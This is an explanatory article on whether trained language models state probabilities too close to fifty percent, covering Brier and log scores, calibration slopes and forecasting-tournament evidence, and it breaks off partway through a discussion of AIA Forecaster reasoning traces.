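# Hedging toward fifty percent in trained language models: evidence, causes and remedies

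## What is a probability statement from a language model, and how is it scored?

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions. People often ask them how likely something is, for example that a bill will pass this year or that the assistant's last answer is right. The reply is a probability statement, which gives a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) for a claim that will turn out to be true or false. Hedging toward fifty percent means stating a probability closer to 0.5 than the model's information supports.

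One complaint about assistants is that they answer "around 50%", with a paragraph of considerations on either side, whether the user asks if the central bank will cut rates in March or if a two-year-old startup will last another year. A probability that stays the same whatever the question gives the user no information. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) counts this as a failure alongside overconfidence, because a model that hedges on every response "provides no useful signal". Builders of forecasting systems seem to expect the problem. The instructions to the model in *AlphaBet* (2026), a project on training forecasting agents, call for moving multiple-choice probabilities away from "a reflexive uniform split" and add, "You must commit." *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of how models forecast events traded on prediction markets,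 provides some evidence for the complaint. It found that most models gave more conservative probabilities than the markets did, even with the market prices in the prompt. Assistants also have a reputation for stating false things with great assurance, and both complaints can be right because they often concern different numbers.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive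 order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Post-training is all the training that happens after the base model has learned to predict text. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction but on examples of questions followed by good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer uses those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score, and then trains the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

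In standard RLHF, the people comparing answers see little besides the text. They can judge whether "70%" sounds reasonable, but no step checks whether the things the model calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

Safety training is post-training meant to make a model refuse, qualify or soften harmful or risky answers. It uses the same tools, and Lambert lists safety among the early, popular uses of RLHF. Safety training is a possible cause of hedging toward fifty percent, because a model that learns to qualify risky answers might also qualify answers to questions that carry no risk.

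### Three different probabilities

**Token probability** is the probability a model assigns to a possible next token, or piece of text. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might assign 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.07 to "Sydney", but the user sees only "Canberra". The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers get low probabilities even when the model has no competing answer. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

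**Verbalized confidence** is the probability a model writes out that its own answer is correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". A reply might read "Canberra, 0.95". The 0.95 is generated text, and nothing in the model's design forces it to match the token probability of "Canberra".

An **event forecast** is a probability the model writes out for an event in the world. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, give the example "I estimate a 20% chance", which a researcher records as 0.2. This number is the model's answer, not its confidence in a separate answer. Dai and colleagues also note that a perfect system would solve every mathematics problem and state a confidence of 1.0 each time, while a perfect forecaster would still have to put 0.6 on some events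 because the world is partly random.

Assistants also express doubt in words, such as "it depends" or "hard to say", which must be converted to numbers before they can be scored. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people, but phrases outside any such list have no agreed number.

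A model can be overconfident by one of these measures and underconfident by another. Kim and Kang showed this by comparing verbalized confidence with token probability for the same answers, which five open models gave to factual questions. In a comparison across three question sets, average verbalized confidence was above the share of correct answers in all fifteen pairings of model and question set, while average token probability, measured after the bare question, was below it in fourteen.

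The token probability depended heavily on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang measured it after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, its average across all twenty pairings rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and it too was now above accuracy in every pairing. So a claim that a model "is overconfident" can be checked only if it specifies both the kind of probability and the prompt.

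Event forecasts also depend on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. But when the prompt framed the forecast as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

### Calibration and resolution

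A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the claims it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. To test this, a researcher collects every claim that received 80%, counts how many came true, and does the same for other probabilities. Few claims receive exactly the same probability, so in practice the researcher sorts them into bins, typically ten. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. This measure is rough, and as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, twenty bins give a different result from ten.

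A forecaster is underconfident if its stated probabilities are closer to 50% than the observed frequencies justify, and overconfident if they are farther from it. An underconfident forecaster might say 70% for things that happen 85% of the time and 30% for things that happen 15% of the time. Its probabilities are too low above 50% and too high below it. A forecaster whose probabilities are too low everywhere has a general bias toward expecting that things will not happen, and moving its forecasts away from 50% would not correct that bias.

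Good calibration is easy to fake. If half the events in a test happen, a forecaster that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. Tian and colleagues make the parallel point about a system that guesses at random between two options. More generally, anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get a calibration error of zero by attaching that number to every answer, as Mucsányi and colleagues describe.

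Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster that always says fifty percent has zero resolution, so its forecasts carry no more information than the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen.

Developers seldom publish even calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The earlier GPT-4 technical report did include them. Evidence on hedging toward fifty percent therefore comes largely from outside researchers.

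### The Brier score and the log score

Two scores take calibration and resolution into account at once. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% for rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, which makes it the one forecast with no risk attached. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it gives figures twice as large.)

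The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is never positive, and higher is better. Many authors flip the sign and treat it as a penalty. With natural logarithms, the 70% forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores −0.69 either way.

The two scores penalize confident errors differently. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, already close to the worst possible value of 1. The log score for the same mistake is −4.6, and it falls to −6.9 at 99.9% and to minus infinity at 100%. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

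Both also apply to verbalized confidence, where the event is "the answer was right". ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen leading models this way in *ConfidenceBench*. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random guesser would have.

### Why the true belief scores best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Let p be the true probability of the event and q the probability that the forecaster reports. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

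p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), depends only on the event. The second is the squared distance between the report q and the true probability p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest at q = p.

If an event has a true probability of 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 1.0 gives 0.20. False certainty is therefore penalized less than reporting 0.5 for this event. A small amount of hedging adds little to the penalty. Reporting 0.7 raises the expected score by only 0.01, the same as reporting 0.9.

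Many natural-looking scores give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Suppose the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, rather than its square. A forecaster who believed the probability was p and reported q would then have an expected penalty of p + q(1 − 2p). For any p above one half, this falls as q rises, so the best report is 100%, even for a forecaster who believes 60%.

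The log score is strictly proper too. Its expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only at q = p. Developers normally use this score to train models on next-token prediction, adjusting the model to raise the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This directly rewards a base model for accurate token probabilities. The reward in RLHF does not, and Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer can also put a proper score into the reward, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) did with the Brier score.

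### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score, averaged over many questions, equals miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies among questions given the same forecast. Resolution measures how far those frequencies are from the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

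In a hypothetical example, four forecasters answer the same set of questions about whether events will happen. The available evidence divides the questions into two equal groups. The events happen for 80% of the questions in one group and 20% in the other, so half happen overall.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
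| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The Brier score rates the underconfident 60/40 forecaster and the overconfident 100/0 forecaster equally, but the log score gives the first an average of −0.59 and the second minus infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel point out more generally that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to fit the use.

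A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the base rate. If only one event in ten happens, 0.16 of that score is miscalibration, and a forecaster who always said 10% would score 0.09.

Suppose an underconfident forecaster says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. Its forecasts already separate the two groups, so anyone with a record of past outcomes can correct them by replacing 60% with 80% and 40% with 20%. No formula can do this for a forecaster that says 50% for both groups. That forecaster scores 0.25 whether it had no evidence or ignored the evidence it had, and telling these cases apart requires knowing what the evidence would have supported.

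## When is an answer near fifty percent a failure?

A forecaster might say 50% because the event is as likely to happen as not, because the forecaster lacks information, or because the forecaster has information but leaves it out of the answer. Only the third case is hedging toward fifty percent.

Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don’t Know* uses a coin flip to show when 50% is an honest answer. A presenter asks for the chance of heads before flipping the coin, and the audience says 50%. The presenter flips the coin, hides it and asks again. Although the result is now fixed, the audience still says 50% because nobody has seen it. Statisticians call the uncertainty before the flip aleatory (due to chance) and the uncertainty after it epistemic (due to ignorance). Once the presenter looks at the coin without showing anyone, 50% is still an honest answer for the audience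 but not for the presenter, who knows the result.

A language model can hedge without intending to withhold information. Here, a model has a piece of information if that information shows up elsewhere in its output on the same evidence, such as in its written reasoning or its token probabilities. For example, a model is hedging if it writes that a bill has no route to a vote and then gives it a 35% chance, but not if it gives 35% because it never found the committee's schedule. Human experts also withhold information. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* mentions weather forecasters who would rather reveal less about how much they know.

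For a forecaster without information, 50% can be the best answer available. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded what four web search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026, and later gave those results to language models. Without search results, the four main models had Brier scores between 0.258 and 0.300, so each would have done better by saying 50% every time. With results from one of the services, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244. The questions were hard by design, since Tao and colleagues had dropped any that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 also scored worse than a constant 50%, even when given scientific evidence to judge.

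### What a calibration test can detect

Suppose that the answer is yes for 85% of the questions in one half of a set and 15% in the other half, and that the evidence shows which half each question belongs to. The table compares five ways of answering. The calibration slope, in the third column, measures whether forecasts are too close to 50% or too far from it.

| Forecasts | Average calibration gap | Calibration slope | Brier score |
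|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | undefined | 0.25 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 4.3 | 0.19 |
| 85% and 15% | 0 | 1 | 0.1275 |
| 97% and 3% | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.142 |
| 50% on a random half of the questions, 85% or 15% on the rest | 0 | 1 | 0.189 |

A developer who compared the two forecasters on calibration alone would pick the one who always says 50%, whose forecasts are useless. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, while the 60/40 forecaster has a calibration gap of 25 percentage points. But the 60/40 forecaster has the better Brier score and separates the two groups on every question.

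The calibration slope does better at finding withheld information. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A researcher takes many forecasts p with known outcomes and finds the numbers a and b that best fit

log-odds of the event happening = a + b × log-odds of p.

The slope is b. When the 60/40 forecaster says 60%, the event happens 85% of the time. The log-odds of 85% are 1.735 and the log-odds of 60% are 0.405, so the slope is 1.735 / 0.405, or about 4.3. The statistician David Cox proposed this kind of recalibration in 1958, according to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, and medical researchers use it routinely. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give 1 as the target. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are too moderate, and a slope below 1 means that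 they are too extreme.

A slope above 1 is evidence of withheld information, because a fixed formula can recover it from the forecasts. But the test cannot detect hedging by a forecaster who always answers 50%, because log-odds of zero stay at zero whatever the slope. It also misses the forecaster in the last row of the table, who ignores the evidence on a random half of the questions and uses it fully on the rest. That forecaster has a slope of exactly 1 and almost the same Brier score as the 60/40 forecaster.

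A slope above 1 also doesn't identify the cause. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) measured slopes on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Political prices on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before the contracts closed. Le gives the example of a 70-cent contract a week ahead, which corresponds to a probability of about 83%. In the last hour before closing, weather prices had a slope of 0.69, so they were too extreme. The traders who set these prices never went through safety training, so a slope above 1 in a language model is not enough to show that safety training caused it.

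### A calibrated forecaster may simply know less

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known suggestion that safety training causes hedging. Their system searched for news and combined several forecasts from versions of GPT-4, and came close to the accuracy of human crowds. It did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, probably because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues hypothesized that this came from the model's "tendency to hedge predictions due to its safety training".

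A commenter on the paper's online presentation objected that the paper also called the system well calibrated. If the system's 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time, the commenter argued, they may be the best it can make with its information, which may just be more limited than the crowd's. The commenter also questioned one of the paper's sample answers, calling it a failure of reasoning because the system seemed not to account for having news from the day the question was about.

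One of the paper's authors replied that the models tend not to give values such as 5% or less, even when the evidence supports them. The author said this need not hurt calibration, because calibration compares forecasts with outcomes only within each bin. The author agreed that the sample answer was a fair point but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from hand-picked examples.

The commenter is right that a calibrated system can make few extreme forecasts without hedging. A forecaster who cannot distinguish the 85% questions from the 15% questions should answer 50% to all of them. The author is also right that a well-calibrated system can still hedge, as the last row of the table shows. But the author's reply gives no evidence that the system's own articles supported more extreme numbers. The comparison with the crowd is not such evidence, because the crowd may have known things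 that were not in the articles.

The paper reports that most of the system's remaining calibration error was underconfidence. Events with forecasts near 0 happened less often than forecast, and events with forecasts near 1 happened more often, which is direct evidence that the forecasts left out some information the system had. However, standard recalibration methods did not improve the system's performance, so the part that a formula could recover was probably small. The system may also have hedged in ways that recalibration cannot correct. Neither finding is evidence about whether safety training was responsible.

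A better test is to give several forecasters the same evidence. Tao and colleagues gave their four models the same evidence, although the market they compared them with could use any information. The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price and varied as widely from question to question, but it had only about half the resolution. This suggests that hedging was not the main problem, because hedging would have bunched the models' forecasts closer together than the market's.

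These models' forecasts seem to have been, if anything, slightly too extreme. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after recalibration, so two perfectly calibrated forecasters with the same spread would have the same resolution. The models had the market's spread but only half its resolution, so some of the variation in their forecasts carried no information.

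To find out why the models trailed, Tao and colleagues took the cases with the largest gaps, gave a model the outcomes, and asked it to identify the fact that would have helped. The model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market probability of more than 50,000 was 99%, and the album sold 61,000.

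Misreading the evidence can produce the same forecast as hedging. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer would be yes only if the canal ran at its maximum. Three of the four models still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%. The forecasts alone do not show whether these models failed to infer that the event was unlikely, or inferred it and then gave a less extreme probability.

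When a model has the information to support extreme forecasts, making them improves its score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared OpenAI's o3 with a weaker model. The two were similarly calibrated in the middle of the scale, but o3 was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. It often gave such forecasts, which helps explain its better Brier score.

### Fifty percent is not neutral

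When most questions of a given type resolve the same way, an answer of 50% gives the less common outcome more probability than its base rate, though people tend to treat 50% as neutral. Forecasting questions usually resolve "no". Le found that 38.1% of resolved contracts on Kalshi ended in "yes", and only 24.0% of weather contracts did.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) includes figures from Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, that show how many points a forecaster can miss out on by always answering 50%. The questions came from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose "baseline score" is a log score rescaled so that 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Answering 50% to every question would score 0, while answering 18.8% every time, the share of comparable questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament,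 would score 22.3 without any knowledge of the individual questions. Each "no" would earn about 70 points and each "yes" would lose about 141, but enough questions resolved "no" to make the average positive.

When most of the events in a set of questions are unlikely, hedging can easily be mistaken for a bias toward "yes". Suppose that four fifths of the events have a 10% chance and one fifth have a 90% chance, so 26% happen overall. A forecaster who hedges by saying 30% for the unlikely events and 70% for the likely ones has an average forecast of 38%, well above 26%. Forecasts above 50% show whether the cause is hedging or bias, because events this forecaster puts at 70% happen 90% of the time, while events that a forecaster biased toward "yes" puts at 70% happen less than 70% of the time.

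The formula for the calibration slope separates a general lean toward "yes", which appears in a, from hedging, which appears in b. Le therefore reads a slope above 1 as underconfidence only when a is close to zero. For a full calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases where the event happened and 200 where it did not. If only 18.8% of questions resolve "yes", meeting that minimum would take over a thousand questions.

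An average Brier score also gives developers little reason to fix hedging on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time and 50 about events that happen half the time. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no insight into the others would average about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who improved from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others would average about 0.10, a better score. The first forecaster might still be far more useful to someone worried about a rare disaster.

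### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

Psychologists found a similar problem in people decades ago. Surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, got suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to open-ended questions, where respondents supply their own number and some used 50% to mean they had no idea. The blip disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with explicit response options.

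Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, explain that people may say "50" as shorthand for "fifty-fifty chance" without meaning the number. This matters to anyone who uses the answers in a calculation. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, developed two ways to correct data already collected. Both estimate how many people would have said 50 on a numeric scale and redistribute the excess 50s among other values. The researchers applied both methods to judgments from experts in groundwater pollution, so the problem can also arise among people who are used to probabilities.

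The format of a probability also affects how people interpret it. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared verbal probabilities, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 participants. The fifty-fifty blip, an excess of responses at fifty percent, was smaller when participants saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

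These studies tested people, but language models learn from text in which people use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", so a model's 50% may sometimes mean that too. If so, its forecasts should cluster at exactly 50%, whereas general underconfidence would shift all of them toward 50%. Multiplying the log-odds would not change forecasts of exactly 50%, because their log-odds are zero, but asking the question differently might make them less common.

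Software can produce a forecast of 50% with no judgment behind it. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one developer describes adding an expensive model to a bot that submits forecasts automatically. The model used up the daily budget after about four questions, and every later forecast silently defaulted to 0.5.

### What hedging costs in a decision

Suppose a precaution costs $70 and prevents a loss of $100, so it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 70%. The true probability is 85%, but the model gives a hedged forecast of 60%. A person who trusts the forecast expects to lose $60 on average without the precaution, so they don't buy it. Their actual average loss is $85, which is $15 more than the price of the precaution.

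If the precaution had cost 40, the same forecast would have done no harm, because 60% and 85% both justify buying it. Hedging does harm when it changes the decision. If the precaution were equally likely to cost any amount from 0 to 100, saying 60% instead of 85% would lose the person about 3 on average. Overstating a low risk can also do harm. With a true risk of 15% and a forecast of 40%, the person would spend 30 on a precaution to avoid an average loss of 15.

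Van Calster and colleagues describe a case of this second kind, though it was caused by general overestimation rather than hedging. Two British models for predicting heart disease were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, but one overestimated the risks. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206. Someone asking an assistant a single question usually has no record of past forecasts with which to correct such an error.

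### The case for caution

Near 0% and 100%, a little caution worsens a forecaster's score only slightly, while a mistake can worsen it a great deal. On the Metaculus baseline score, moving from 97% to 99.9% gains about 4 points if the forecaster is right and loses about 490 if the forecaster is wrong, so the move raises the expected score only if such forecasts are wrong less than about once in 116 times. Saying 97% when the true probability is 99% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

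Developers therefore often cap their bots' forecasts, for example by allowing nothing below 3% or above 97%. A cap does not necessarily withhold information, because the model may have misread the question. If it misreads the rules of one question in fifty, that error rate is a reason not to forecast 99.9%, however strong the evidence seems. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one developer reports losing 90 points because the bot did not account for Metaculus's assumption that the event in a question has not happened yet.

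The survey evidence for caps is weak. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) covers 39 developers whom Metaculus questioned after its Fall 2025 bot tournament. Among the 29 prize winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with better results, the strongest of any feature. But *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* (2026), which reports the next survey, found a correlation of −0.03 among 41 bots from the Spring 2026 tournament. That comparison included bots that won nothing, so it does not exactly repeat the earlier one. None of the 33 features tested in the second survey had a statistically significant relationship with the score after correction for the number of tests.

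A cap also doesn't correct overconfidence within the range it allows. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. A cap at 3% and 97% would not have changed those forecasts.

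## Do language models' forecasts sit too close to fifty percent?

Some language models' forecasts sit too close to fifty percent, but this isn't true in general. Systems built on GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 rarely gave very low probabilities, and at least one was measurably underconfident. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the direction of the error varied with the model, the prompt and the kind of question. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies that required the model to give a number, often with a prompt that told it to act as an expert forecaster. An assistant asked a casual question in a chat may answer differently.

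### GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that drew 843 participants. They analyzed the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 had no internet access, but it received Metaculus's background text for each question and a prompt telling it that it was a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record). Its average Brier score was 0.20, against 0.07 for the human crowd's median forecast. With so few questions, GPT-4's advantage over a constant 50% forecast was not statistically significant.

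Schoenegger and Park suspected that RLHF had drawn GPT-4's forecasts toward 50%, so they compared the spread of its forecasts with the spread of the crowd's. The standard deviation was about 21 percentage points for GPT-4 and about 29 for the crowd. The difference was in the expected direction but far from significant (p = 0.47), and they concluded that their data did not support the hypothesis.

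Even a significant difference might have meant only that GPT-4 knew less than the crowd. What matters is whether GPT-4's forecasts were too close to 50% for their own accuracy, and the published averages allow a rough check. Suppose someone multiplies each forecast's distance from 50% by a factor k. If B is the original Brier score and D is the average squared distance of the forecasts from 0.5, the factor that gives the best Brier score is

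k = 1/2 + (0.25 − B) / 2D.

For GPT-4, D was about 0.048, which makes k about 1.0, so moving its forecasts away from 50% would not have helped. For the crowd, D was about 0.095 and k about 1.4, so the crowd was more underconfident than GPT-4. But with 23 questions, GPT-4's k has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so the data are compatible with either considerable hedging or considerable overconfidence.

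Halawi and colleagues built a system that gives a language model the kind of recent news GPT-4 lacked in that tournament, and tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. Without news, the best of the 14 models they tried scored 0.208, and most did about as badly as always forecasting 50%, or worse. The full system scored 0.179, and the crowd scored 0.149.

The signs of hedging come from a separate set of 840 validation questions, which Halawi and colleagues also used to tune the system. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system's Brier score was better than the crowd's, at 0.199 against 0.246. When the crowd was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system's score was worse by 0.04, even though Halawi and colleagues report that its accuracy was 7% higher there. A 20% forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.04, so the system's forecasts seem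 to have been on the right side of 50% but too close to it. The system also improved more slowly than the crowd as questions neared their end, which Halawi and colleagues thought might be hedging even as the evidence became more decisive.

The system's advantage over an unsure crowd nearly vanished on the test questions, where it scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. The evidence that it was underconfident near 0% and 100% is stronger, but the system's design may have caused some of that underconfidence. Each final forecast was a trimmed mean (an average that gives the most extreme values less weight or none) of six forecasts. Near 0%, a forecast can be too high by much more than it can be too low, so disagreement among the six tends to raise the average.

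The team had also guarded against overconfidence when they fine-tuned one version of GPT-4 on forecasts that had beaten the crowd. They saw that rewarding lucky extreme forecasts could make the model overconfident, so they discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's.

Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so these results are history.

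### Bots against professionals in 2024

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus ran a tournament for forecasting bots and compared the median forecast of nine leading bots with that of ten professional forecasters on 113 questions. The professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50% and made far fewer forecasts below 20%.

The outcomes suggest that the bots leaned toward "yes" rather than hedged. Events that they put at 29% happened 12% of the time. Either fault could explain this, but the two would push high forecasts in opposite directions. If the bots were only hedging, correcting their forecasts would mean multiplying the log-odds by about 2.2, and events they put at 72% should have happened about 89% of the time. If they were only leaning toward "yes", it would mean subtracting about 1.1 from the log-odds, and the same events should have happened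 about 46% of the time. Metaculus found that the bots' calibration curve lay below the ideal line, and read this as a bias toward "yes". On the five questions where the bots did worst against the professionals, they had forecast between 70% and 75%, and all five resolved "no".

The bots also gave inconsistent answers to related questions. One set asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion, whether it would exceed $2 trillion, and whether it would fall between the two. The last two probabilities should add up to the first, but across such sets the bots' sums averaged 1.24 times what they should have been. Either explanation could account for this, because either fault would raise the probabilities of unlikely outcomes.

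Metaculus concluded that the bots also knew less than the professionals, because the bots' average forecasts differed less between questions that resolved "yes" and questions that resolved "no". The difference was 21 percentage points for the bots and 36 for the professionals. But hedging also shrinks this difference, so a smaller one is not enough on its own to show that the bots knew less. In the earlier example of questions with true probabilities of 85% and 15%, the forecaster who says 85% and 15% has a difference of 49 points, while the one who says 60% and 40% has a difference of 14.

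The next tournament, in the fourth quarter of 2024, gave a clearer result. The best bot, pgodzinai, competed alone against the ten professionals, and both sides were well calibrated. For calibrated forecasters, the difference between the average forecast on questions that resolved yes and the average on those that resolved no equals resolution divided by uncertainty, so a smaller difference means less resolution. The difference was 26 points for the bot and 44 for the professionals, so the bot had about 60% of their resolution.

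The bot's forecasts were again less extreme. The lowest fifth averaged 7%, against 2% for the professionals, and the highest fifth averaged 76%, against 87%. Because the bot was calibrated, stretching all its forecasts by a fixed formula would not have helped it. It needed better information. It gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company while putting the company's value at $1.2 trillion, when the correct figure was $3.6 trillion. (Nvidia did not finish first, so the mistake happened to earn the bot a good score.)

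### Prompts and market prices in 2025

By mid-2025, the same model could look calibrated or underconfident depending on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro came close to ideal calibration when asked directly for a probability, but performed much like the other models when the prompt framed the forecast as a narrative. The narrative prompt also made two Claude Sonnet models very underconfident. An unusual prompt may therefore produce hedging that users would not see in ordinary use.

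*LLM-as-a-Prophet* provides better evidence of hedging. The researchers gave every model the same news sources and market prices for 1,367 events, and most models still gave more conservative probabilities than the market. These models had seen the crowd's conclusion, even if they lacked the crowd's reasons. A model may have good reason to doubt a particular price, but regularly answering closer to 50% is harder to justify unless the prices themselves are too extreme.

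Like Halawi and colleagues, *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models tended to do best against markets when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. Hedging would produce this pattern, but so would any error of a fixed size, because *TimeSeek* measured each model's Brier score relative to the market's. Suppose the price is the true probability and a model misses it by ten points, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. At a price of 50%, the market's expected score is 0.25, so the model does 4% worse. At 95%, the market's expected score is 0.0475, so the same miss makes the model 21% worse.

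### Two reasoning traces from the AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) make the hedging claim most directly in *AIA Forecaster*. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several agents search the news and forecast separately. The system then reconciles the results and moves the final forecast away from 50%. They write that models often give a forecast of about 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85, and 0.95 when the outcome is certain. They support this with the improvement they report from the final adjustment and two example excerpts from o3's written reasoning.

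In the first, the question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would have a positive total return between July 21 and August 20, 2024, which it did. o3 put the historical share of positive months at about 61% and began with an estimate of 0.62. It then listed some risks, such as the Federal Reserve sounding less willing to cut interest rates, and lowered its estimate to 0.60.

This is weak evidence of hedging. One positive month does not make 60% a bad forecast, and nothing in the excerpt would justify 80% or 90%. The two-point reduction came with specific reasons for expecting a lower return, which is ordinary forecasting. o3 did make a small mistake when it described 0.60 as slightly above the base rate, which it had just put at 61%.

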